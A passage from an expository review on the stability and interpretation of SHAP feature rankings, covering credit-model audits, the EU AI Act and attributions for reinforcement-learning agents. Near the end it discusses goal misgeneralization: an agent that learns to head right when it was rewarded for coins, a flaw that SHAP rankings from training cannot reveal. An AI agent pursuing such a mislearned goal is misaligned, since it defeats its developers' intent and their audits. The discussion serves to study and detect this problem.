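If only the first two comparisons show a large difference, the markets mostly differ in their inputs. If the last comparison also shows a large difference, and it is more than retraining alone would produce, the models have learned different things. That still doesn't prove that prices move for different reasons, as the example of the two hospital laboratories showed.

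None of these comparisons checks the predictions, so the auditor should also test each market's models on outcomes from the other.

The later period needs its own comparison because agreement within one period is weak evidence of agreement in the next, as the maize trials showed. If there are several later years, she should report each separately, because averaging can hide a reversal. Li and Ni give an example from a set of science questions. The language model Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lost by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average puts Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points.

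### Order, sign, shape and size

Even a feature that ranks first may have no overall sign to compare. *ϕ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a model that adds the square of one feature to a multiple of another. A simple case is f = x₁² + x₂, where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The importances are 0.97 for x₁ and 0.80 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. But its effect is U-shaped, so the best straight line through it is flat, much as with rain in the maize example. In a finite sample the line will tilt slightly up or down by chance, so two domains could show opposite signs for x₁ even when its effect is the same in both.

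Kim and colleagues suggest supplementing the ranking with a linear regression. They fit it to the model's predictions using the features with the highest SHAP importance, then list each feature's coefficient next to its importance. They also report how much of the variation in the predictions the regression reproduces. If it reproduces little, the coefficients' signs don't summarize the model well. Their stability check resamples the explained cases but keeps the model fixed, so an auditor would have to repeat it on several trained models to include variation from retraining.

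To compare the shape of effects, she can divide each feature's values into ten equal groups and plot the average SHAP value in each. The plots would show the U-shaped effect of x₁ and whether it has the same form in both domains. To compare their size, she should use both the importances and their shares of the total.

### Testing one pair of features

A single correlation for the whole ranking doesn't show which parts of the order to trust. Caraker and colleagues propose testing pairs of features. Train M models, subtract one feature's importance from the other's in each, and compute

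Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

If Z is below 1.96, they treat the order as unreliable. With only five models, the usual threshold for a 5% test is 2.78, because the estimated standard deviation is so uncertain. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a 5% test would flag about nine or ten pairs even if no features really differed.

A high Z also doesn't mean the next model will show the same order. Caraker and colleagues say the reversal rate is at most about 2.5% once Z reaches 1.96, but their own formula, Φ(−Z/√M), gives 19% at that Z with five models and 35% with 25. Training more models makes it easier to detect a small average difference without making any single model more reliable.

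The Z-test therefore tests whether two features differ in importance on average. An auditor who wants to know whether retraining would change their order should look at the reversal rate. If the models differ only in their seeds, almost any difference will become significant with enough models, including one that arose by chance in the dataset they share.

To check whether the ranking transfers, she can run the test in both markets. If order imbalance clearly outranks spread in both, that part of the ranking transfers. If the order is clear in both but opposite, that part reverses. Otherwise, she can't tell whether it transfers. Li and Ni use much the same rule to compare language models, naming one the winner only if it is clearly ahead in every setting.

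Averaging importances over more models makes the order of the averages more reliable. To keep the chance of a wrong order below 5%, the number of models should be at least

M = 2.71σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between two features' importances and σ is its standard deviation across models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. If the features are equally important, Δ is zero and no number is enough, so the auditor should report a tie.

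For the hardest pair in the breast cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest nuclei, the formula requires about 120 models. Averages of 25 models still gave the less common order 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report that the reversals stopped at 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they probably had only one such average.

### Ranking groups of features

When the order of correlated features is unreliable, we can rank them as a group. Caraker and colleagues suggest looking for groups among features with correlations above 0.5, testing the order within them, and reporting each group's total importance with a warning that the order inside it is unstable. For example, an auditor might report that three measures of nucleus size together rank first, without saying which of the three matters most.

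Adding the SHAP values of correlated features within each case, then taking absolute values, is better than adding the features' separate importances. In the earlier example, two features have a correlation of 0.99 and the outcome is their sum plus noise. The models x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ make similar predictions. Adding the separate importances gives 1.60 for the first model and 3.19 for the second, so the second appears to rely on the pair twice as much. Adding the SHAP values first gives 1.59 and 1.61, because the opposing effects in the second model partly cancel.

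The feature groups must be the same in both domains, even if the correlations differ. Grouping also makes chance agreement more likely, as in the daily cryptocurrency study, and can hide a real change within a group. It is useful for testing whether two markets rely on the same kinds of information, but not whether they rely on the same data feed.

### Rewarding features that are consistently useful

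Sometimes a researcher wants a short list of features that are worth expensive follow-up, such as genes to test in a laboratory. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, designed a score for this purpose. They repeatedly resample the data, refit the model, and compute each feature's importance on the cases left out of the sample. They then combine three properties. Activity is the share of refits in which the feature has any importance at all. Strength is its median importance in those refits. Stability is its strength divided by the standard deviation of its importance across all refits. The score is the product of the three:

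RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s

where P₀ is the share of refits with zero importance, m is the median of the nonzero importances, and s is the standard deviation.

A feature that every model uses, with a median importance of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, scores 50. A weaker feature with a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 64, so it ranks higher. That may be sensible when choosing genes, but it means a RoSHAP ranking is not a ranking by importance. The ranking can also differ between domains just because one has more data and therefore steadier importances, so an auditor studying transfer should separately compare how many models use each feature, its median importance and its standard deviation.

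In a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, only ten features carried signal. RoSHAP with 1,000 refits placed eight of them in its top 12. A single SHAP run placed five there (five in the paper's table, four in its text) and gave the strongest of the ten an importance of zero. RoSHAP with ten refits also placed eight in the top 12, but it ranked the lowest of the ten 317th, compared with 85th with 1,000 refits. Xiang and colleagues don't compare RoSHAP with a plain average over the same refits, so the improvement may come mostly from refitting many times. They also leave variation in the model's own seed to future work.

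### Averaging with DASH

DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), the method proposed in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, averages over models that differ on purpose. It has five stages:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly chosen settings, letting each tree use only 10% to 50% of the features.
2. Keep the models whose validation scores are close to the best.
3. Start with the best model and keep adding the one that uses features most differently from those already chosen, up to 30 models.
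4. Compute interventional SHAP values for each chosen model on the same cases, and average them.
5. Flag features whose SHAP values vary a lot between models relative to their importance.

The table gives the average rank correlation between repeated runs of DASH, the single tuned model, and a much simpler method that trains 30 models with identical settings but different seeds and averages their SHAP values.

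| Data | One tuned model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Simulated with nonlinear effects, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

On the simpler simulated data, averaging over seeds did as well as DASH. Its agreement on the top five features was higher, 0.92 against DASH's 0.86, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. DASH did better on the nonlinear data and the breast cancer data.

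The elaborate third stage seems to contribute little. Replacing it with a random choice among the good models gave a stability of 0.919 on the breast cancer data, almost the same as the full method. On the superconductor data, taking the models with the best scores gave 0.976, better than DASH. Most of the gain comes from averaging, and some from varying the settings.

In the simulations, the last stage's instability index had a rank correlation of about −0.99 with the features' true importance. The researchers take this as validation, but the correlation suggests that the index mostly reflects which features are unimportant, because dividing by a small importance makes almost any variation look large.

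Averaging over models can't remove the variation that comes from the data. In the simpler simulation, DASH's stability was 0.995 when every run used the same data, but 0.977 when each run used new data. The three real datasets in the table also stayed the same across runs, so an auditor shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.925 between rankings from two separate groups of breast cancer patients.

### Does the average describe any real model?

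The main objection to averaging SHAP importances across models is that a firm deploys a single model, which may use features differently from the average. Suppose the firm's model uses x₁ and ignores its near-duplicate x₂, while half of the other models the firm could have trained do the opposite. The average gives the two features equal importance. If the data feed for x₁ fails, the firm's model loses all the information the two features share, but an engineer who relied on the average would expect it to lose only half.

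*First-Mover Bias* replies that DASH checks the deployed model's explanation and doesn't replace the model. If the deployed model ranks x₁ far above x₂ and DASH's average ranks them equally, the firm learns that the order could easily have been different. This is useful, but it doesn't help an engineer who is debugging the deployed model. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and advise reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, beside the average.

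A better reason to average across training runs is to learn about the data. Our auditor wants to know whether Bitcoin and Litecoin prices depend on the same features, and the quirks of a single run can obscure the answer. The average shows what this kind of model tends to learn from each market. It is the wrong explanation for a customer who wants to know why a bank refused her loan, because one particular model made that decision.

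Averaging can make each feature's share of the credit less accurate, even as a description of the data. In another simulation, the outcome depended on only one feature, and a second, irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. A single tuned model gave the irrelevant feature 6.8% of the credit, and DASH gave it 8.9%. At a correlation of 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%. Every method ranked the two features correctly in every run, so averaging did not make the order any more stable.

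A firm can also avoid the mismatch by deploying a model that averages the predictions of all the models. Shapley values add up across models, so the averaged model's SHAP values equal the average of the individual models' SHAP values, provided they all use the same background data. On the simpler simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging the 30 models trained with different seeds also predicted slightly better than the single tuned model, with a typical error of 0.576 against 0.613. However, the firm would have to run all 30 models for every forecast.

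## What a stable ranking tells an auditor about a decision model

Suppose a bank uses boosted trees to decide who gets a loan. An auditor retrains the model many times, and income ranks first by SHAP importance every time, including in the bank's other regions. Whether this stability is enough evidence depends on the claim she wants to make.

| Claim | Does the ranking bear on it? | More direct check |
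|---|---|---|
| The model relied mostly on income | Yes, for the cases explained | Scramble income and see how much the scores change |
| A higher income would have changed this decision | Very little | Change the income and run the model again |
| The model relies on a proxy for race | Partly | Replace the suspected proxy, and compare decisions between groups |
| The model will work in another region | Very little | Test its predictions there |

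In the jaw-pain study discussed earlier, the feature rankings hardly changed at the new hospitals, but the models were much less accurate there.

### What the model used

A ranking is best suited to the first claim, because interventional SHAP importance measures how much each feature moves the model's score. But a loan decision also depends on a cut-off. Suppose the score is 3 × income + 2 × existing loans, where the two features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the bank approves every score above 0, half of the applicants get a loan. If it raises the cut-off to 3.6, only 16% do. This changes the decision for about a third of applicants, although the model, SHAP values and ranking stay the same.

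Two models with the same SHAP ranking can make different decisions about the same applicants. One bank may treat existing loans as evidence of reliability and use the score 3 × income + 2 × existing loans, while another may treat them as a burden and use 3 × income − 2 × existing loans. Both models have the same feature importances, with income first. With a cut-off of 0, the banks disagree about 37% of applicants.

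A global ranking also does not explain why one person was refused. Income ranks first at the second bank, but an applicant whose income is 0.5 above average and whose existing loans are 2 above average scores 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 and is refused because of the loans.

### What would change a decision

People who have been refused a loan usually want to know what they could do differently, but they can't in general infer this from SHAP values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive value for income doesn't guarantee that more income would raise the score, and that a value of zero doesn't guarantee that income is irrelevant.

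A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose a quarter of the background cases fall in each income band.

| Income | Under $40,000 | $40,000–50,000 | $50,000–60,000 | Over $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Score from model B | 90 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

The average score is 50 in both models, so an applicant who earns $49,000 and scores 60 gets a SHAP value of +10 for income from either one. The global importance of income is also the same, at 25. But a $2,000 raise would increase the applicant's score to 70 in model A and reduce it to 30 in model B. In any model with a single feature, an applicant with an average score gets a SHAP value of zero for that feature, even though the score depends entirely on it.

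The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the total being attributed, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the score rises or falls as income increases from its present value. She can use any rule she likes, as long as it relies only on the attributions. Let sensitivity be the rule's guaranteed chance of recognizing a falling score, whichever model produced it, and let specificity be its guaranteed chance of recognizing a rising one. Then

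specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule guaranteed to recognize falling scores at least 90% of the time can't be guaranteed to recognize rising scores more than 10% of the time. That is no better than tossing a coin, which guarantees 50% for each.

The proof works by adjusting the model far from the applicant. The attribution depends on an average over the background cases as well as on the model's response near the applicant. For any local response and any attribution, we can therefore find a model that has both, by changing its output for distant background cases until the average produces that attribution. This requires some background cases outside the applicant's neighborhood and a class of models flexible enough to vary freely there.

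Neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply, but linear models aren't, and an auditor can recover a linear model's coefficient by dividing the feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its background mean. The theorem doesn't strictly cover boosted trees, because they produce steps instead of the sloping lines used in the proof. But boosted trees have the same problem, because they could learn models A and B, which are both step functions.

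Bilodeau and colleagues use a very simple family of models to answer the objection that this is a worst case that ordinary training may rarely produce. The family is f(x) = ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with background data in which x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6, the SHAP value is 0.4a − 1. This is positive only if a is above 2.5, but the output rises with x whenever a is above 0.5. The SHAP value therefore has the wrong sign when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

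They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and moved each numerical feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range. SHAP values were close to useless for predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and for finding which features the output was most sensitive to. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the case in question, did much better on some datasets. These experiments didn't include boosted trees, so they are weaker evidence about our bank's model.

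Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a direct approach, which is to change the input and run the model again. They show how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than some rate L. To detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ, n random trials succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials succeed 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features change together, and by one estimate ten features would take about 20,000. This guarantee doesn't apply to trees, because their scores jump suddenly, but an auditor with access to the trees can get an applicant's exact curve. As income changes, the score can jump only at the income thresholds in the trees, so one run between each pair of neighboring thresholds is enough.

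### When SHAP values are informative

The theorem is about the attribution for a single case. If the auditor plotted the SHAP value of income for many applicants, she would see it rise with income in model A and fall in model B. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) sets out what else must be true for such a plot to be a good guide to the model.

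Their first condition is local stability: similar people get similar SHAP values. If each of ten SHAP values varies by at most 0.02 within a group of similar patients, the predictions for that group vary by at most 0.2, because the values add up to the prediction. The researchers prove that SHAP values carry information about the model if they come with a region where they are this stable, the region covers some of the population, and the tolerances are small enough. Local stability is about different people under one model, so a ranking that stays the same after every retraining can still fail this condition.

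Even locally stable SHAP values can give the wrong direction for a feature's effect. In one heart disease model, the SHAP value of age rose with age among a patient and the 50 most similar patients, but raising only that patient's age lowered the predicted risk.

The earlier product model f = x₁x₂, where the SHAP value of x₁ is ½(x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ + μ₂), shows how this can happen. Suppose x₂ averages 3 in the background data but is −1 for our patient. Each extra unit of x₁ then raises the SHAP value of x₁ by 1 and lowers the SHAP value of x₂ by 2, so the prediction falls by 1. For all patients with x₂ = −1, a plot of the SHAP value of x₁ against x₁ is a straight rising line.

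This can't happen if the model is additive, with no interactions between features. Few useful models are fully additive, but many may be nearly additive among similar cases. To check, Günther and colleagues measure the variance of each feature's SHAP value among nearby people with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε for each of d features, some additive model matches the real one in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the typical error could be as large as 0.1, which is a lot for a predicted probability.

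They propose that providers issue an "explanation card" with each explanation. The card for a doctor plots the SHAP values of similar patients and a band showing how much the prediction changes when their ages change. If the band is wide, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to judge the effect of age. The band is the most useful part of the card. It is made by changing inputs and rerunning the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

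For a refused loan applicant, the card gives a change that would lead to approval and the conditions under which this advice holds. It uses no SHAP values. In an example based on German credit data, the applicant should increase her savings to 100 marks. This works as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but a change in her job or in the number of people she supports could undo it. The researchers have yet to test whether people understand the cards better than ordinary explanations.

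### Income, debt and the reason for a refusal

According to Caraker and colleagues (May 2026), the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. The researchers worry that these reasons may depend on a random seed.

In one example, a credit model uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which have a correlation of about 0.85. With the same data and settings, income ranks first under one seed and the refusal letter cites insufficient income, while the ratio ranks first under another seed and the letter cites excessive debt.

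They suggest this could happen in about half of retrainings, but they found smaller effects in most of their tests. In simulated credit data where income and the ratio had a correlation of 0.99, the two swapped ranks 8% of the time. In the real Lending Club loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

In the most worrying result, from a simulation with five kinds of income, such as salary and bonuses, correlated at 0.7, the main reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models was used for 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants. If that figure counts every applicant for whom at least one model gave a different main reason, any two models would differ on fewer applicants. In another test by the same researchers, the share of reasons that changed was 20% at a correlation of 0.3, zero between 0.5 and 0.7, and 28% at 0.9, so correlation alone is a poor guide to how often the reasons will change.

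I don't think this instability makes the letter wrong. If the bank's model refused someone mainly because of her income, a letter that cites income is accurate, even if a model trained with another seed would have relied on a different feature. Caraker and colleagues would average over 25 models and cite both features as joint reasons. If the bank's own model hardly used the ratio, a letter citing both would be less accurate than the original. The applicant may still reasonably feel that the reason was arbitrary, since the bank could just as easily have trained a model that gave a different one.

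Either letter also has a practical problem. Someone who earns $5,000 a month and pays $2,000 toward debts has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%. A raise to $5,500 lowers the ratio to about 36%, so income and the ratio change together. SHAP treats them as separate inputs, and neither SHAP value on its own gives the effect of the raise. The bank can find that effect by recalculating the ratio and running the model with both new values.

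### Proxies for a protected trait

A lender can leave race out of its model and still use zip code, which may serve as a proxy for it. Suppose an auditor flags the model if zip code ranks above income. Caraker and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of audit, with three assumptions:

- The proxy and the other feature have a correlation above some threshold.
- Their average importances over many training runs are similar.
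- The auditor examines only one model.

The theorem gives a one-half chance of flagging the model, apart from a small correction when the importances aren't normally distributed. Two audits of separately trained models would then disagree half the time.

However, the second assumption is too weak to show that the audit is a coin flip. That would require the two features to be equally important on average, but the assumption allows their average importances to differ by up to about 1.96σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between training runs. If zip code's average importance is higher by σ, the audit flags 84% of models, and two audits disagree 27% of the time. If it is higher by 1.96σ, the audit flags 97.5% of models, and two audits disagree 5% of the time.

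The two auditors disagree because they are examining different models. If both examined the bank's actual model, with the same background data and cases, they would get the same ranking. Caraker and colleagues write that the audit's conclusion depends on the seed and not on how much the model actually relies on the protected trait. But the seed helps determine how much the model relies on zip code. If training happened to produce a model that relies heavily on zip code, that reliance is still real and affects the people the model refuses.

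A more serious weakness of such an audit is that even a perfectly stable ranking can miss discrimination. Suppose 5% of applicants live in a neighborhood for which the model subtracts 20 points. That feature's importance is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 20 = 1.9 points. A feature that raises half of all scores by 3 points and lowers the other half by 3 has an importance of 3, so it ranks higher. Yet losing 20 points may prevent everyone in that neighborhood from getting a loan.

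The ranking also can't show that a feature is a proxy for race. The auditor needs data on race for that, which she can also use to compare approval rates and errors between groups. She can also replace each applicant's zip code with one from another neighborhood and count how many decisions change.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for a deployer, such as a bank that buys a credit model, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 13 doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method.

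Caraker and colleagues argue that providers must disclose the instability of SHAP rankings as a known circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. They cite Article 13(3)(b)(ii), but on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, that wording is in point (iii), and point (ii) is about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Point (iii) also concerns circumstances related to the system's use, so a provider that supplies one fixed model could argue that the results of other seeds are unrelated to its use. A provider that retrains the model every month would find that harder to argue. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that no regulator has reviewed their interpretation.

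These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to Leaseurope (2026), but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to postpone them after delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under the revised *Article 113*, the duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

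Article 86, not Article 13, gives the loan applicant a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues explain that people can ask the bank for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision seriously affects them and other EU law doesn't already give them this right. Article 86 isn't postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those are postponed, so it may have little effect before December 2027. EU data protection law already requires some explanation of fully automated decisions.

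### Explaining a model and certifying a training process

Whether retraining matters depends on what the auditor is examining. In the breast cancer data, the average concavity of the cell nuclei and the average number of concave points swapped ranks in 42% of comparisons between retrained models. Caraker and colleagues note that published studies still report an order for such pairs. Each order may be correct for the model in that study, but a team that repeats the training may well find the opposite.

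If the bank will keep using the same model, the auditor doesn't need to know what other seeds would have produced. She needs the model, the cut-off, the background data and a representative set of applicants to run the direct checks and compute SHAP values. In either kind of audit, she should be cautious about explanations the bank supplies, because the bank can manipulate them.

An auditor certifying a process that produces a new model every month should train several models the way the bank does, varying the training data as well as the seed, and run the same applicants through all of them. She can then report how many applicants would get a different decision from another model, and how many would be refused again but for a different main reason. Both numbers could be large even if every model had the same feature ranking.

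## Feature attributions as evidence about learned agents

A learned agent is a trained system that chooses a sequence of actions, each of which affects its later inputs. A trading program that buys 1,000 coins leaves fewer for sale, and a self-driving car that turns left records a different street than if it had turned right. This feedback can change a feature's importance even when the agent stays the same.

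Suppose we train a car to imitate a human driver from two inputs, the road ahead and a dashboard light that is on while the car brakes. The driver brakes 20% of the time, for five seconds at a stretch, and the car makes ten decisions a second. A model that ignores the road and predicts the driver's next decision by copying the light is wrong only when braking starts or stops. That happens twice in every 250 decisions, so the model is right 99.2% of the time. On the driver's recordings, its SHAP importance is 0.32 for the light and 0 for the road.

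When this model drives the car, it never starts to brake, so the light never comes on. If the auditor takes both the cases and the background data from the car's own trips, the importance of the light falls from 0.32 to zero. The model hasn't changed, but its actions have removed all variation in the feature it relies on.

A model trained to imitate a driver may learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on, although the light is an effect of the driver's decision to brake, not its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this kind of failure in 2019 and called it causal confusion. A SHAP ranking can help auditors detect it. If the light ranks above the road in the driver's recordings, an auditor can switch the light on by hand on an empty road and see whether the car brakes.

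### Explaining an action, an outcome or a prediction

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards often counting for less.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things an auditor might want to explain: an action, the return it leads to, and a prediction of that return. Shapley's formula can divide any of these among the features of the state. Only v(S), the payoff when the features in S are known, has to change:

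- For an action, v(S) is the average probability of that action over the states the agent visits that match the present one on the features in S.
- For an outcome, v(S) is the expected return if the agent uses those average probabilities whenever it is in this state, and its usual policy everywhere else.
- For a prediction, v(S) is the average predicted return over the matching states.

Their main example is a car that follows road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the sign shows a right arrow and 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, it shows a left arrow and 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. Each turn costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to an equally short route, but turning right at the second would have taken the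 car off the map, for a return of −1.

To explain the right turn at the first junction, we start with neither feature known. The car turns right at one of its two junctions, so the probability of a right turn is 0.5. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction, which raises the probability to 1. Whichever feature we learn first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

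For the outcome at the second junction, a car that knows neither feature turns the wrong way half the time and has an expected return of 4. Knowing either feature raises this to 9, so each gets an attribution of 2.5. At the first junction both features get zero, because either turn gives a return of 8. The prediction starts at 8.5, the average return over the two junctions. The first sign lowers it to 8 and the second raises it to 9.

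| What we explain | Arrow's share, first junction | Arrow's share, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| The turn the car made | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The return | 0 | 2.5 |
| The predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The distance and the arrow have the same shares. At the first junction, the arrow affects which way the car turns but not how well the trip goes, so an auditor looking for inputs that could cause harm should use the outcome row.

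Positive and negative shares can cancel when they are averaged into a global ranking for an agent. The arrow's share of the probability of turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second, which average to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that shares for actions and predictions always average to zero over the states the agent visits, because the baseline for the shares is itself an average over those states. Global importance avoids this cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging.

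Engineers have applied SHAP to agents that control traffic signals and power grids, but Beechey and colleagues found that earlier work often left unclear whether it was explaining the agent's behavior, the outcome of that behavior, or the agent's prediction of the outcome. Some studies explained the agent's value function, which predicts its return. A game of tic-tac-toe shows why that can mislead. If both players play perfectly, every game is a draw and the predicted return is always zero. Every square therefore gets zero credit for the prediction, including the two with opposing marks that the agent must block to avoid losing. Those two squares get the most credit in the explanation of the outcome.

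The shares can also have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets a large positive share for the next guess and for the return, because the agent needs it to choose well, but a large negative share for the predicted return, because a clue of zero would have left only BB.

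Exact calculations are feasible only for small problems. The largest example, a four-by-four Minesweeper board, has 16 features and about 175,000 states. For larger problems, an auditor has to estimate which states the agent visits, and errors in that estimate will affect the shares.

People can also find plausible explanations for wrong attributions. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the same researchers accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's x and y coordinates and interpreted the swapped values. They corrected the mistake in the later paper.

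### Two goals with one explanation

The road-sign calculation is a form of conditional SHAP because it averages only over matching states. Suppose one car follows the arrow, while another ignores it and turns right at 10 miles and left at 2. They behave identically at both junctions, so conditional SHAP assigns the same shares to both cars' turns. At a new junction with a left arrow and a distance of 10 miles, the first car turns left and the second turns right.

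If two agents start in the same situations and act identically in every state they visit, they also visit the same states equally often. Their conditional SHAP values for actions must then be identical, even if they would act differently in states they never visit.

Interventional SHAP does distinguish the two cars, because it pairs the left arrow with the 10-mile distance. It gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance zero for one car, and the reverse for the other. Beechey and colleagues mostly avoid this version because an agent's response to an impossible state may be meaningless. But if the new combination could occur after deployment, our auditor needs to know how the agent would respond to it.

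Interventional SHAP has a blind spot too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses a game-playing agent that earned a reward only for collecting a coin. In training, reaching the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but turns out to be wrong later, even though its developers specified the reward correctly.

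We can simplify the game to two features, whether an obstacle is ahead and whether the coin is ahead or behind. Two agents jump over obstacles, but one heads for the coin and the other always heads right. If the coin is to the right in every training level, the coin feature never varies. Replacing it with its value from a background case changes nothing, so its SHAP importance is zero for both agents. If obstacles are ahead half the time, the obstacle feature has an importance of 0.5 for jumping in both agents.

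The two rankings are identical under either version of SHAP, and would stay identical if the auditor retrained each agent a hundred times and got the same behavior. But if she puts the coin behind each agent, only one turns around.

A few unusual levels in the data barely help to distinguish the agents. If the coin is behind the agent in one state out of 1,000, the coin feature has an importance of 0.002 for the coin-seeking agent's choice of direction and zero for the other agent's. An auditor would probably dismiss such a small difference.

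Training has a similar difficulty. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent with the wrong goal can be close to optimal on average when situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. If each coin is worth 1 point and only one level in 1,000 separates the goals, the agent that always heads right loses an average of at most 0.001 points per level.

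The paper proposes training agents to minimize their worst expected regret, where regret is how far their return falls short of the best possible. Pursuing the wrong goal has a regret of 1 on the unusual level, however rare that level is. The paper proves that approximately minimizing the worst regret protects against goal misgeneralization in its setting. An auditor can apply the same idea by reporting separate results for situations where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior.

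Only some failures in a new setting are goal misgeneralization. The definition that Langosco and colleagues proposed in 2022, as described in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), requires that the agent earn little of the true reward and that its behavior fit a goal-directed policy better than one without a goal. An agent that runs skillfully past the coin would qualify, while one that falls into a pit might not. A SHAP ranking from training can't show that either condition is met.

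### Testing explanations by intervention

Researchers often explain game-playing agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents, all based on such maps, from 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

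In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks, which lets the ball reach the top rows, and the tunnel lights up on the saliency map. Atrey and colleagues tested the well-known claim that this highlight shows the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. They shifted the wall of bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel but kept its shape. If the agent recognized tunnels in general, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

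The second test used Amidar, a maze game with enemies, in which the score display was often as salient as the player's character. The agent might have learned that a rising score is good, or it might have used the score to look up its next move, since the game always unfolds the same way. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers.

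All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, and the resets and random numbers clearly hurt its performance. But the saliency of the display stayed close to its original pattern in every case, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in points (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency map correctly identified an input the agent used, but it was nearly useless for predicting what would happen when that input changed.

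In the third test, enemies close to the player seemed to be more salient, as if the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 recorded frames, one enemy's distance and saliency had a modest correlation of −0.28. When the researchers moved that enemy closer or farther away, the correlation was −0.03, so the pattern in the recorded frames must have come from something else that varied with distance.

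These experiments cover two games and one training method, and saliency maps aren't SHAP values. An agent might also recognize tunnels only on one side of the screen, which would make the original claim partly right. Still, the procedure that Atrey and colleagues recommend is just as suitable for a SHAP ranking. It involves turning each explanation into a claim that links a highlighted input to something the agent has learned and to a behavior, then changing the input inside the game to test the claim. Erasing pixels instead can produce a screen that the game would never display.

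### Language-model agents

A language-model agent reads instructions, messages and the results of its own earlier actions, such as searching the web or running programs. Its input has no fixed columns, so an auditor must first choose what to treat as the players in Shapley's game.

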